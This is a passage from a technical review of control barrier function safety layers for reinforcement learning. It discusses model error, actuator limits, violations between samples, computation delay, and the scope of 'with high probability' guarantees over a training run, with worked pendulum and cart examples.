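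y′ ≈ y + v sin θ Δt + ½v cos θ ωΔt²,

which is linear in the action. To allow for numerical error, the method adds a margin to the barrier condition. With a fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, this margin shrinks with the fifth power of the control step. It does not cover physical errors such as a wrong mass.

The shape of the barrier also affects how hard it is to find a safe action. If the model is linear in the action and the barrier h is concave, as it can be for staying inside an ellipse, the allowed actions form a convex set, and standard solvers can reliably find the nearest one. Avoiding a round obstacle usually requires a barrier that is not concave. The allowed actions may then lie in separate regions, such as one for passing on the left and another for passing on the right. *Computing Safe Control Inputs using Discrete-Time Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (Usevitch, Paredes Salazar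 and Goel, 2025) uses matrix-valued barriers to find safe actions for some nonconvex safe sets by convex optimization, and tests the method on a simulated bicopter.

Some curved barriers still give a linear constraint. *Tractable Compositions of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2020) divides the state into x₁ and x₂ and uses barriers of the form μ(x₁)x₂ + ν(x₁). If the action affects only the next value of x₂, the barrier condition is linear in the action, however curved μ and ν are. For a mass with position x₁ and velocity x₂, the condition is linear under the Euler model but generally not under the exact model, because there the action also changes the next position.

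Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues (2022), in *Safety of Sampled-Data Systems with Control Barrier Functions*, show how accurate the one-step model can be while keeping the optimization problem convex. Their result covers systems in which the action drives the last of a chain of integrators, such as a robot arm whose torques set its joint accelerations. If a concave barrier depends only on position, the two-stage midpoint rule includes the action in the predicted position and keeps the problem convex. If the barrier also depends on velocity and is still concave, Euler's method is enough. With more stages, the action can pass through the nonlinear dynamics, so convexity is no longer guaranteed.

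They also prove that such approximate models can give what they call practical safety. For any chosen distance from the safe set, however small, there is a control step short enough to keep the real system within that distance at the sampling instants. The proof requires the actions to stay bounded as the control step shrinks, and some position barriers violate this requirement.

### When the error depends on the action

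In the pendulum task of Cheng and colleagues, the nominal model's error depends on the torque, so a Gaussian process (GP) that takes only the state as input cannot remove it, however much data it has. The calculation below uses their equations, again with G = 10, to show what can go wrong.

Torque u enters the next angle with the coefficient 3δt² in the simulated pendulum and 3δt²/1.4³ ≈ 1.09δt² in the nominal model. Subtracting the nominal prediction from the true next angle leaves the residual

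4.29 sin θ δt² + 1.91u δt².

At the full torque of 15, the second term is about eight times as large as the first term at 1 radian. For each state, the GP learns the residual under the torques previously applied there, and uses the same correction for every new torque.

A learned correction to the one-step model can make the layer too permissive. Suppose δt = 0.05 s, η = 0.2 and h = 1 − θ, and the pendulum is at 0.95 radians, moving outwards at 1 rad/s. The barrier condition requires the next angle to be at most 0.96. The nominal model predicts 1.022 with zero torque and 0.981 with full opposing torque, so the layer applies the full torque of −15 and uses slack. The real pendulum responds more strongly than the model predicts and reaches 0.918, so the GP learns a residual of −0.063. If the layer also adds this residual to the zero-torque prediction, it gets 0.959 and allows zero torque.

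Later the policy proposes zero torque in the same state. The corrected model predicts 1.022 − 0.063 = 0.959, so the layer does not correct the action. The true next angle is 1.031, which is outside the safe region. Full torque would have prevented this.

An uncertainty margin of about 0.012 radians or more would have kept the pendulum inside, but the GP may not provide it. With fixed kernel settings and noise variance, the GP's uncertainty depends on where the measurements lie, not on how much the residuals vary, so it shrinks as measurements accumulate near this state, even if different torques have produced very different residuals there.

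The published runs had no recorded violations. The correction network makes this failure less likely because it tends to output an opposing torque near the edge, but the confidence bound in the proof still does not apply to this error. The GP could represent the error if it also took the action as an input, but its mean would then generally be nonlinear in the action. To keep the quadratic program, the GP would need a kernel whose predictions are affine in the action.

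### Barriers that the actuators cannot enforce

Even with a perfect model, a barrier on position alone can require more braking than the actuators can deliver. For a cart approaching a wall, the barrier condition sets a speed limit proportional to distance. A cart that follows this limit loses a fraction η of its speed v in each step, so the braking required is about

(η/Δt)v.

At 1 m/s with η = 0.1, the cart must brake at 1 m/s² with a 10 Hz loop and at 10 m/s² with a 100 Hz loop. The faster loop needs harder braking because it starts to brake only about 10 cm from the wall, compared with about a metre at 10 Hz. A cart that can brake at no more than 2 m/s² needs 25 cm to stop from 1 m/s, so at 100 Hz it would still hit the wall at almost 0.8 m/s with its brakes fully on.

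When the action is a force, the braking can also be uneven. Take a cart at 1 m/s, 0.9 m from the wall, with a control rate of 10 Hz and η = 0.1. Coasting for one step would leave 0.80 m, but the condition requires 0.81 m. With the exact model, the layer has to brake at 2 m/s², which slows the cart to 0.8 m/s. At the next decision, the condition allows coasting again. The layer can alternate between hard braking and almost none, with peaks of about twice the average.

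Converting η to match a fixed decay rate α per second removes the dependence on the control rate. The required braking is then about αv, which still grows with speed. With α = 1 per second, a cart at 10 m/s has to brake at about 10 m/s².

Taylor and colleagues simulate a pendulum from a grid of starting states. In one extreme case, it starts at an angle of 1 radian, the edge of the safe set, and moves outward at 5 rad/s. Their barrier depends only on the angle, and their controller has no torque limit. At a sampling period of 0.05 s, the barrier condition requires an opposing torque about 200 times the most that gravity can exert. Halving the period roughly doubles this torque, so the bounded-action requirement of their theorem fails for this barrier. The worst distances from the safe set in their simulations fell once the sampling periods were short enough, but a motor with limited torque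 could not reproduce this improvement.

With a barrier that includes velocity, the safety layer can start braking early enough. One simple choice is h = d − τv, where τ is a time in seconds. With τ = 0.5 s at 50 Hz, each 1 m/s² of braking changes the next value of h by 0.0102, which is 51 times as much as it changes the next position. At the boundary, the required braking is about v/τ at any control rate. At high speeds this exceeds the available braking, so the barrier is valid only up to a certain speed.

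The stopping distance gives a barrier without that limit. If the actuators can always produce an acceleration b away from the wall, let

h = d − v²/(2b)

while the cart moves towards the wall, and h = d otherwise. Full braking reduces the distance to the wall and the stopping distance by the same amount, so h stays constant until the cart stops. The condition therefore always has a solution while h ≥ 0, for any control step and any η between 0 and 1. This barrier is curved, so it doesn't fit the quadratic program of RL-CBF, but it is concave, so with the exact linear model of the cart the problem remains convex.

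For more complicated machines, a designer can start building the barrier from a manoeuvre known to avoid danger. *Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars* (2025) builds on a method that constructs a discrete-time barrier from a safety function and an evasive manoeuvre. In the cart example, the safety function would be the distance to the wall and the manoeuvre would be full braking. A poor manoeuvre makes the safe set smaller than it could be.

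### Finding and certifying a valid barrier

When no such manoeuvre is obvious, the designer has to search for a barrier and check it. Fochesato, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization* that even the check is NP-hard in general. They also explain why searching for a barrier and a controller together is harder in discrete time than in continuous time. In discrete time, the unknown barrier is evaluated at the next state, which depends on the unknown controller, so one unknown function sits inside another. In continuous time, for the usual control-affine systems, the controller is only multiplied by the barrier's gradient.

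Fochesato and colleagues avoid this difficulty for linear systems. They restrict the safe set to an ellipsoid and the controller to a linear function of the state, which turns the joint search into a convex program for the largest suitable ellipsoid. If the disturbances are bounded, the system stays safe for an unlimited number of steps. The main theorem assumes no limits on the size of the actions, and an extension adds actuator limits.

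*Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Shakhesi, Katriniok and Heemels, 2025) covers nonlinear systems with actuator limits. The method trains a candidate barrier on sampled states, then tries to verify it everywhere. The verifier divides the state space into boxes, finds the best action at the centre of each box, and checks whether that action satisfies the barrier condition throughout the box. If not, it splits the box and tries again. When it finds a state where the condition may fail, the method adds that state to the training data and trains a new candidate.

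Finding a barrier took about eight minutes for a two-state polynomial system and about twelve for a cart-pole (a cart balancing a pole). Both certificates apply to Euler-discretized equations, with steps of 0.1 s and 0.01 s respectively. The polynomial system includes a disturbance of up to 0.04, and this bound could also cover discretization error if the designer accounted for it. The cart-pole equations have no disturbance term, so their certificate doesn't account for any difference between the Euler model and a real cart-pole.

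Mulagaleti and Del Prete certify a barrier by checking a finite set of states. The barrier condition must hold with some margin at each sampled state. If neighbouring states can't differ too much in their barrier values and next states, the condition also holds between the samples. The margin is larger deep inside the safe set, so fewer samples are needed there. In an example with two state variables and actions between −2 and 2, sampling less densely there cut the number of samples from about 2.8 million to 274,000 at one setting, and the check took 15 seconds.

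The proof needs an upper bound on how strongly the next state depends on the current one. One estimate that Mulagaleti and Del Prete suggest is the largest value among sampled pairs of states, but this is only a lower bound. A certificate based on it could be wrong if the sampling missed a region where the system is more sensitive.

Verification time in Shakhesi and colleagues' method and the number of samples in Mulagaleti and Del Prete's both grow exponentially with the number of state variables. A simulated walking robot can have 17 state variables, so people who train one behind a barrier layer usually work with an uncertified barrier.

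### A robust filter with a learned linear model

*Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* replaces the physical model with one learned entirely from data. It describes the system by an extended state z, which contains the original state and 32 nonlinear functions of it. In these coordinates the model is linear:

z′ = Az + Bu.

The method fits A and B to 10,000 transitions from random actions. A barrier that is affine in z then gives a linear constraint on the action, so the layer can use a quadratic program even for a nonlinear system.

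The fit is only approximate, so the filter adds a margin ρ:

h(Az + Bu) ≥ (1 − η)h(z) + ρ.

The method sets ρ to the 95th percentile of the model's error in predicting barrier values on 2,000 held-out transitions. Unlike the GP in RL-CBF, this margin includes errors that depend on the action. Forward invariance follows if the error never exceeds ρ and the program never needs slack. The first condition is doubtful by design, since the error exceeds ρ on about one in twenty held-out transitions. A trained policy also visits different states from those reached by the random actions used for calibration.

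The experiments combine the filter with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm, and use three random seeds. The cart-pole has a position limit, the quadrotor has a minimum altitude, and the two running robots, Walker and HalfCheetah, have a speed limit. The table gives the share of unsafe steps in evaluations at the end of training. SAC-Lagrangian is a version of SAC that adjusts a penalty for violations as it learns.

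| Task | ρ | With filter | SAC | SAC-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, balancing | 0.0009 | 0% | 23.0% | 20.4% |
| Cart-pole, tracking | 0.0009 | 0% | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| Quadrotor, hovering | 0.0013 | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Quadrotor, tracking | 0.0013 | 0.4% | 12.5% | 1.5% |
| Walker | 0.698 | 37.0% | 77.8% | 3.3% |
| HalfCheetah | 1.782 | 82.8% | 97.9% | 97.7% |

The quadrotor example shows why the barrier's relative degree matters. When the barrier depended only on altitude, the action had almost no effect on the predicted barrier value. Adding vertical velocity to the barrier made the effect 40 times as large, and the filter could then make useful corrections.

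The reported numbers for cart-pole, which looks like the strongest result, are inconsistent. The stated position limit is 0.2 m on either side of the centre, so the smaller of the two barrier values can never exceed 0.2, but the paper reports a minimum of about 1.94 for balancing. On that task, the filtered agent also had almost the same return as plain SAC and the same average cost (9.6), although its violation rate was reportedly zero and SAC's was 23%. The filter and its violation count may have used a much looser limit than the stated one. If so, the violation rate of zero does not show that the cart stayed within 0.2 m. It also does not describe the whole run, because the smallest barrier value was below zero at the start of training and became positive during the first 20,000 steps.

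For the running robots, cost and violation rate also don't match, but in the opposite direction. For the unfiltered agents, the cost per episode is 1,000 times the violation rate, as expected if each unsafe step in a 1,000-step episode adds 1 to the cost. The filtered HalfCheetah has a cost of 191 but a violation rate of 82.8%, so the filter appears much more helpful when judged by cost than by violation rate. On Walker, SAC-Lagrangian was safer by both measures and had a slightly higher return.

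The paper attributes the poor results on these robots partly to a constraint that becomes trivial when ρ is large or the robot is already too fast. This explanation doesn't follow from the inequality, because a larger ρ always makes the condition stricter. At Walker's reported minimum of h = −7.81, with η = 0.9, the next barrier value would have to be at least 0.1 × (−7.81) + 0.698 ≈ −0.08, so the robot would have to remove almost all of its excess speed in a single step. No motor could do that, so the program has to use slack. The high slack rates reported for both robots support this reading.

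ρ is large because the robot's velocity changes abruptly when a foot hits the ground, and the linear model predicts such jumps poorly. Adding more nonlinear functions of the same kind did not reduce the error much. The paper proposes ρ as a test of whether the filter will work, since it can be computed before training. But ρ has the units of the barrier h (metres for the cart, metres per second for the runners), so its size means little unless it is compared with how much the actuators can change h in one step.

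Changing η did not solve the problem on Walker. At η = 0.7, the filter overrode the policy in 85% of steps, and the average return fell to about 26. At η = 0.5, the condition was usually impossible to satisfy, and 84.5% of steps were unsafe. Each of these two settings was run with only one seed. All the settings had looked safe after 150,000 of the million training steps, because the robot had not yet learned to run fast enough to reach the speed limit.

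## Is an agent that is safe at every decision step also safe between steps?

An agent that is safe at every decision step is not necessarily safe between steps, because the discrete-time barrier condition limits the value of h only at the next decision. Even if the safety layer has a perfect one-step model and finds an allowed action every time, the machine can still leave the safe set between decisions.

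### A mass that overshoots between samples

Suppose a mass must stay at x ≤ 0. The control step is Δt = 0.1 s, the barrier is h = −x and the barrier rate is η = 1, so the layer only requires that the next sampled position is not positive. The mass is at x = −0.01 m, moving towards the limit at 1 m/s. The exact one-step model is

x′ = −0.01 + 0.1 + 0.005a,

so the condition x′ ≤ 0 allows any acceleration up to −18 m/s². If the policy proposes to coast, the layer applies −18 m/s² and the next sample is exactly x = 0. In between, the position is

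x(t) = −0.01 + t − 9t².

The mass crosses the limit after 11 ms, peaks at +0.018 m after 56 ms, and is outside until the next decision.

If the policy keeps pushing outward, the same thing happens again and again.

| Time | Position | Velocity | Acceleration the layer permits | Furthest position before the next decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | −0.01 m | +1.0 m/s | −18 m/s² | +0.018 m |
| 0.1 s | 0 | −0.8 m/s | +16 m/s² | 0 |
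| 0.2 s | 0 | +0.8 m/s | −16 m/s² | +0.020 m |
| 0.3 s | 0 | −0.8 m/s | +16 m/s² | 0 |

From 0.1 s on, x = 0 at every sample, but the mass spends half its time outside the limit. Because it starts and ends each interval in the same place, its average velocity over the interval is zero. Acceleration is constant within the interval, so the velocities at the two ends must be equal and opposite. The mass overshoots the limit by at most vΔt/4, where v is its speed at the samples. A log that records the state only at decision steps would contain no violations.

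Reducing η to 0.1 increases the overshoot to about 2.5 cm. The samples approach the limit gradually, but the velocity still alternates, at almost 1 m/s in each direction. A faster control loop shrinks the overshoot. At 100 Hz, a mass that reaches x = 0 at 1 m/s overshoots by only 2.5 mm, but bringing it back to the limit by the next sample requires an acceleration of −200 m/s².

Part of the problem is that the barrier ignores velocity, but including the stopping distance doesn't fully solve it. Suppose the actuator can brake at 20 m/s² and the mass is 1.6 cm from the limit, moving outward at 0.8 m/s. Full braking would stop it exactly at the limit. The layer permits braking at only 12.8 m/s², because by the next decision the mass will be back at the limit and moving inward. In between, it goes 9 mm past the limit. This can happen whenever the mass can stop and reverse within one control step.

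### Practical safety

One response is to accept small violations, as in the practical safety of Taylor and colleagues, which covers only the sampling instants. They argue that conditions covering the time between samples usually depend on constants that are hard to estimate, and that overestimating them makes the controller very cautious. They also argue that at high sampling rates, violations between samples may be too small to matter or even to detect. That is reasonable at 1,000 Hz, but a 2 cm violation at 10 Hz is easy to detect and could be enough to cause a collision.

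The proof requires the approximate model's error over one step to shrink faster than the step itself, so that halving Δt more than halves the error. Once the state is outside the safe set, the barrier condition requires it to recover by an amount roughly proportional to Δt. For a short enough step, the recovery exceeds the error, and a slightly enlarged set becomes forward invariant at the sampling instants.

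The proof can also be extended to cover the time between decisions. If the state never changes faster than some rate M, it can move at most MΔt from the last sample before the next decision, so the whole path stays within MΔt of the enlarged set. The argument again requires bounded actions, but in the example the layer needs a deceleration of 2v/Δt at the limit.

### Margins for the whole interval

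The alternative is to tighten the condition at each decision so that it covers the whole interval. Breeden, Garg and Panagou, in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, compare several ways to do this. The least cautious starts from the discrete-time barrier condition and predicts h from its current rate of change ḣ:

h(x) + Δt ḣ(x, a) − ½Δt² D ≥ (1 − η) h(x).

D is the largest downward second derivative that h can have during the interval, over all reachable states and allowed actions, or zero if h can't curve downward. The left-hand side is therefore a lower bound on h at the next decision.

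This protects the whole interval. At time t after the decision, h is at least h(x) + tḣ − ½t²D. As a function of t, this bound is a parabola that curves downwards, or a straight line if D = 0. It is not negative at either end of the interval, so it can't be negative in between.

Breeden and colleagues measure caution by the physical margin, which is how far inside the boundary the tightened condition can forbid further approach. With the condition above, this margin shrinks with the square of the control step. With the earlier methods they compare, it shrinks only in proportion to the step, except while it is still enormous, when it can shrink faster. For a simulated robot that had to steer around an obstacle of radius 10, with a step of 0.1 s, the smallest achievable physical margin was 0.013 for their method, 0.54 for a simpler improvement on earlier work, and about 10⁴² for the earlier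 method itself. Three of the more cautious conditions made the simulated robot turn away from its target.

The method works only if the action appears in ḣ. For the mass, this rules out h = −x but allows h = d − τv, where d is the distance to the limit. If h stays nonnegative at all times, the mass never approaches faster than d/τ, so it never crosses the limit.

*Zero-order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* avoids this restriction by working backwards from the predicted next state. It adds a buffer r to the barrier condition:

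h(next state) ≥ (1 − η) h(current state) + r, with r ≥ GMΔt.

Here G bounds the size of the gradient of h, and M again bounds how fast the state changes. During one interval h can change by at most GMΔt, so if h is at least r at the end, it was never negative during the interval. The method works for a position barrier as long as the predicted next position depends on the action.

This requires a large buffer. Suppose the mass never moves faster than 1 m/s or accelerates at more than 20 m/s². M must include the acceleration, even though acceleration does not change the position directly, so the formula gives a buffer of 2 m at 10 Hz. Bounding ḣ directly is equally valid and reduces the buffer to 10 cm.

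For this mass, an even smaller margin of a_maxΔt²/8 is enough. If the mass is at least a distance d inside the limit at both ends of an interval, its bounded acceleration keeps it at least d − a_maxΔt²/8 inside the limit in between. The table compares the margins in metres of barrier value, with η = 1.

| Method | Barrier | Margin at 10 Hz | Margin at 50 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-order barrier, general formula | −x | 2.0 m | 0.40 m |
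| Zero-order barrier, direct bound on ḣ | −x | 0.10 m | 0.02 m |
| Breeden and colleagues | d − τv | 0.10 m | 0.004 m |
| Direct calculation for constant acceleration | −x | 0.025 m | 0.001 m |

None of these margins guarantees that an allowed action exists, and each makes the barrier harder to enforce. With τ = 0.5 s at 10 Hz, the margin in Breeden and colleagues' condition adds 2 m/s² to the required braking.

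Newer papers extend these ideas to harder cases. *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control* (2025) uses a second-order Taylor expansion over the sampling interval to handle barriers of high relative degree. *Adversarial Robustness for Matrix Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2026) also covers high relative degree and adds conditions for several agents with matrix-valued barriers. *Safe Payload Transfer with Ship-Mounted Cranes* (2025) adapts zero-order barriers to moving obstacles and uncertain dynamics.

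### Which guarantees allow random exploration?

Many proofs in control theory assume that the controller is Lipschitz in the state, meaning that the action changes by at most a constant L_k times the change in the state. An exploring agent usually breaks this assumption because it draws new noise at each decision, so it can take two very different actions in the same state.

In *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, Bahati, Ong and Ames (2023) start with a controller k that would be safe if it updated the action continuously. Under a zero-order hold, the system receives k(x_i), computed from the last sampled state x_i, instead of k(x) for the current state x. They treat the difference as a disturbance and apply input-to-state safety, a theory that bounds how far a disturbance of a given size can push the system out of the safe set. The state moves by at most BΔt in one control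 step of length Δt, where B bounds its rate of change. If k is Lipschitz continuous with constant L_k, the two actions therefore differ by at most L_kBΔt. For any allowed violation of the barrier, they can calculate a control step short enough to stay within it.

A second version is meant to avoid violations altogether by adding a term to the action that pushes h upwards. The original safe set is then forward invariant if the control step is short enough, but how short again depends on L_k. The proof also requires the action to affect ḣ everywhere on the boundary, which rules out a position barrier for the mass, and it does not account for actuator limits. In the paper's cruise-control simulation, the car still violated the safe distance when sampling was too slow. A third version recomputes the action whenever the barrier condition is about to fail, which requires monitoring the system between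 decisions.

The argument may be adaptable to exploration, because the proof only compares actions within one interval, and the noise is constant within it. For a given noise value, the policy and safety layer together could still be Lipschitz. But the designer would need one constant L_k that holds for every noise value and every policy the agent has during training. A neural network's Lipschitz constant can be large, and it changes with each learning update.

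The margins of Breeden and colleagues hold however the agent chooses its actions, because they compare the effect of the same held action in two states. Bahati and colleagues instead compare the held action with the one the controller would now choose in the same state. The guarantee of Breeden and colleagues covers any sequence of held actions within the actuator limits that satisfies the tightened condition at each decision. The zero-order barriers give an equally general guarantee, given their bounds on the gradient and the dynamics.

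Practical safety is closer to these two results. Taylor and colleagues prove their theorem for controllers that are bounded functions of the state, without requiring them to be Lipschitz. The proof uses only the bound on the action and the barrier condition, so it should also work for random actions that satisfy both.

In every case, the agent has to add its exploration noise before the safety layer checks the action. If it adds noise afterwards, the system receives an unchecked action.

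### Unknown dynamics and held actions together

The margins described so far assume that the designer knows or can bound the dynamics. During training, the dynamics model is often partly wrong, so the layer has to allow for both model error and motion between samples.

Niu, Zhang and Clark (2021), in *Safety-Critical Control Synthesis for Unknown Sampled-Data Systems via Control Barrier Functions*, do this without probabilities. They assume that the dynamics are unknown but that the designer knows bounds on their size and on how quickly they vary with the state. They also need recorded transitions from inside the safe set. The method works in three steps:

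1. It takes a recorded transition and divides the change in state by the time that passed. By the mean value theorem, each component of the result equals that component's true rate of change at some moment during the transition.
2. It widens this estimate into an interval. The interval is wider when the current state or the new action is further from the recorded one.
3. It checks the barrier condition for the worst case in the interval, with a further margin for how far the state can move before the next decision.

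If the resulting optimization problem has a solution, the system is guaranteed to stay safe for the whole control step. But there may be no solution, because the condition includes a term equal to twice the product of the state's speed and the bound on the gradient of h. This term comes from a very rough bound on how much the gradient can change within one step, and it does not shrink with faster sampling or more data. Near the boundary, the condition therefore allows only slow movement, even directly away from the boundary, and at the boundary no action can satisfy it.

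Niu and colleagues test the method on a simulated DC motor whose current must stay between −1 and 1, with a control step of 0.01 s and data from 200 random trajectories. The motor stayed safe, and its current stayed further from the limits than under a controller that knew the dynamics. However, the theoretical bounds are very loose. If the angular velocity is also between −1 and 1, the motor's equations bound the state's movement in one step at about 6.4, while the safe range for the current is only 2 wide. The sampling margin is then about 2,450, and the barrier condition would have to allow h to fall by more than 2,450 per second, although h is at most 1.

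*Safe Barrier-Constrained Control of Uncertain Systems via Event-triggered Learning* (Lederer, Begzadić and colleagues, 2024) uses a GP instead. The unknown part of the dynamics has the form f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the action. The GP's kernel has the same structure, so its prediction is affine in the action. RL-CBF would need this kind of kernel to learn errors that depend on the action.

The layer needs at least the direction in which an action will change the system, so the method requires the GP's estimate of g to be larger than its error bound. When the estimate gets too close to the bound, the controller takes a new measurement. It may first have to increase the action in the direction that the barrier condition allows, because a very small action provides little information about g. Data collection is event-triggered because it depends on the uncertainty rather than a fixed schedule.

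For held actions, the layer subtracts a margin φΔt from the side of the barrier condition that limits the action, where

φ = ((L₁ + L₂)u_max + L₃)(f_max + g_max u_max).

The first bracket bounds how quickly the terms of the barrier condition change with the state, using their Lipschitz constants L₁, L₂ and L₃. The second bounds how fast the state can change. The continuous-time version of the method requires the original controller to be Lipschitz. The sampled-data proof does not need this because it compares the same held action in two states. It therefore also works when the proposed actions are random, as long as the layer filters them and the action stays within its limits.

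The guarantee covers the time between two GP updates and holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Each update produces a new model that needs a new error bound, so the failure probabilities add up, and the guaranteed probability of safety over N periods is 1 − Nδ. Lederer and colleagues use δ = 0.01, and their sampled-data simulation triggered 77 updates, so the guaranteed probability for the whole simulation is 0.23. The actual probability of staying safe may be much higher, but the theorem does not prove that.

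In the simulation, a car with a desired speed of 24 m/s follows another car at 14 m/s. With a control step of 0.01 s, the following car kept a safe distance but never reached its desired speed, even when it was far behind, because the margin and the larger actions for data collection made it brake. With a step of 0.0001 s, the result was almost the same as in continuous time.

The simulation probably did not use the margin from the theorem. Lederer and colleagues give f_max as 49,000, although rolling resistance slows the simulated car by only about 0.3 m/s² at 24 m/s. With f_max that large, φΔt would be at least 32,000, and the car would need about 490 m of extra distance to satisfy the condition. In the simulation, it kept only slightly more distance than in continuous time.

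### Computation delay

All of these results assume that an action takes effect at the moment of measurement. On a real machine, the previous action continues while the computer reads the sensors, runs the policy and solves the safety layer's optimization problem. A simulator usually pauses while this happens, so simulated training does not include the delay unless the designer adds it.

At 1 m/s, the mass travels 2 cm before an action applied 20 ms late takes effect. In the example at the start of this section, it would already be 1 cm outside the limit when braking began. If it coasted until then, the same −18 m/s² would let it peak 3.8 cm past the limit, and it would still be 3.2 cm past the limit at the next sample. The delay therefore breaks even the guarantee at the sampling instants.

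A less cautious margin can increase the delay because it takes time to calculate. Breeden and colleagues report that calculating their least cautious margin for the robot's current state took about 18 ms per decision. At its top speed of 5 units per second, the robot moves 0.09 units in that time, about seven times the physical margin of 0.013. They also give a single margin for all states, which the designer can calculate in advance.

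If the delay is known, the layer can use the action that is still running to predict the system's state when the new action takes effect, then check the barrier condition from that state. Singletary, Chen and Ames (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays*, develop barrier conditions for held actions with delay and state uncertainty, and test them in real time on a detailed simulation of a Segway. The conditions stay affine in the action, so they still fit a quadratic program. If the delay varies, the layer also needs a margin for the variation. At 1 m/s, each millisecond of uncertainty about the delay adds 1 mm of uncertainty about the position.

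## What does "with high probability" cover over a whole training run?

A guarantee based on a Gaussian process (GP) usually holds with probability 1 − δ, but what this probability covers depends on the kind of bound used. In the proof for RL-CBF, Cheng and colleagues start from an interval that contains the model error at one state with probability 1 − δ. They conclude that the system stays in the safe set forever with the same probability, but that conclusion needs a much stronger bound.

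### Three bounds that look alike

Let d(s) be the model error at state s, and let μ_n(s) and σ_n(s) be the GP's mean and standard deviation after its nth refit. With a multiplier k, the interval at s is μ_n(s) ± kσ_n(s). Three statements about these intervals differ only in where "for all" stands:

- Pointwise bound: for each state s, the interval at s contains d(s) with probability at least 1 − δ.
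- Uniform bound: with probability at least 1 − δ, the intervals at all states contain d.
- Run-wide bound: with probability at least 1 − δ, the intervals at all states contain d after every refit.

A 95% pointwise bound allows the intervals to be wrong at 5% of states on average, and an agent that explores widely will probably reach some of those states.

Forward invariance requires the barrier condition to hold at every state the system reaches, under the model the layer is using at that moment. If the model never changes, a bound that holds uniformly over states is enough. During training the layer keeps refitting its model, so the proof needs a bound that holds over the whole run, or at least over all the states the agent visits. RL-CBF sets k_δ = 2 and has only a pointwise bound, which holds with high probability at each state considered separately.

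The difference is easy to miss in print. Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning*, write their GP bound with "for all states" outside the probability, which makes it pointwise. They then say that trajectories stay in their safe set with probability 1 − δ. Their formal theorem is more careful and gives each step its own share of the permitted risk. (Their safe set comes from a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from a target state that the controller keeps reducing, and not from a barrier.)

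### The arithmetic of 180,000 steps

If the barrier depends on one state component, such as the pendulum's angle, only errors in one direction reduce h. A normally distributed error exceeds two standard deviations in that direction with probability 2.3%. One hour at 50 Hz contains 180,000 decisions, so the error would fall outside the interval on the dangerous side at about 4,100 of them. The proof does not cover those steps, though not all of them lead to a violation, because the policy may propose an action well within the limit.

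By the union bound, the probability that at least one step fails is at most the sum of the failure probabilities of the individual steps. At 2.3% per step, this sum passes 100% after 44 steps, which is less than a second. To keep the sum at 5%, each step's failure probability can be only 5% divided by the number of steps.

| Decisions | Time at 50 Hz | Permitted failure probability per step | One-sided multiplier |
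|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 s | 0.05 | 1.6 |
| 500 | 10 s | 0.0001 | 3.7 |
| 100,000 | 33 min | 0.0000005 | 4.9 |
| 180,000 | 1 hour | 0.00000028 | 5.0 |
| 100 million | 23 days | 0.0000000005 | 6.1 |

The multiplier grows slowly because a normal distribution has very thin tails, but going from 2 to 4.9 can still matter a lot. For the pendulum from the RL-CBF example, at 0.8 radians and moving outwards at 1 rad/s, a torque of about −14.3 was enough with k = 2 and an uncertainty margin of 0.01. With k = 4.9 the margin is 0.0245, and even the full torque of −15 falls short of the condition by 0.013. The layer then needs slack, so the first part of Lemma 1 no longer applies.

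The larger multiplier also relies on the normal distribution being accurate far out in the tail, and a few thousand held-out measurements are too few to check a failure probability of one in two million.

### Why the per-step probabilities do not multiply

The errors at different steps are not independent, because d is one fixed function and the GP's errors at nearby states are correlated. The probability that all 180,000 steps succeed therefore can't be calculated by multiplying the per-step probabilities, which at 97.7% per step would give 0.977^180,000, or about 10^−1,800.

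At 50 Hz, a pendulum moving at 1 rad/s travels 0.02 radians between decisions. Under a common kernel, the squared exponential with a length scale of 1 radian, the values of d at two angles this close have a correlation of 0.9998 before any data arrive. Measurements reduce the correlation between the remaining errors but do not make the errors at neighbouring states independent. In the extreme case, the pendulum stays at one angle and the layer uses the same interval at every decision. All the steps then succeed together with probability 97.7%, however many there are, and a wrong interval stays wrong at every step until the next refit.

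The union bound is valid for any correlation between the errors, though it becomes very pessimistic when they are strongly correlated. It requires the stated probability to hold at the states the agent visits, which depend on d. If d is a random draw from the GP's prior, and the GP uses all past transitions before each decision, the interval has the stated probability at the current state. But RL-CBF updates its GP only after each episode. During the episode, every new state contains information about d that the GP has not yet used, so even the 97.7% is not guaranteed at that state.

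A uniform bound avoids both problems. If d lies within the intervals at all states, every prediction is covered however long the run lasts, so there are no per-step probabilities to add or multiply. For a system without random disturbances, the probability of safety is then 1 − δ for as long as the model stays the same.

### Bounds from function-space norms

To get a uniform bound, most recent work treats d as a fixed unknown function, not a random draw. Each kernel defines a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which is a space of functions built from weighted sums of the kernel centred at different points. A function's norm in this space is larger if the function takes large values or varies quickly compared with the kernel.

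Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a bound of this type. It assumes that the error of the prior model has norm at most B in each state component. With probability at least 1 − δ, the GP's prediction error is then at most βσ for every state and action, every state component and every refit, where

β = B + √(2(γ + 1 + ln(m/δ))).

Here m is the number of state components. The information gain γ measures how much the n measurements so far could reveal about the unknown function. It is the largest possible value of ½ ln det(I + K/σ_w²), where K is the kernel matrix for n inputs and σ_w is the standard deviation of the noise.

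For example, suppose the model error is a weighted sum of two known functions, such as a friction term and a gravity term, with unknown weights. Let B = 1, m = 2, σ_w = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, with the kernel scaled so that it never exceeds 1. Then γ is at most 10.8 and β at most 6.6 after 1,000 measurements, and these limits rise to 16.0 and 7.4 after 180,000. These values of β are larger than the 5.0 multiplier from the union bound, but β grows only with the information in the data, so it stays the same once data collection stops, however long the system runs. For flexible kernels, γ and β can be much larger.

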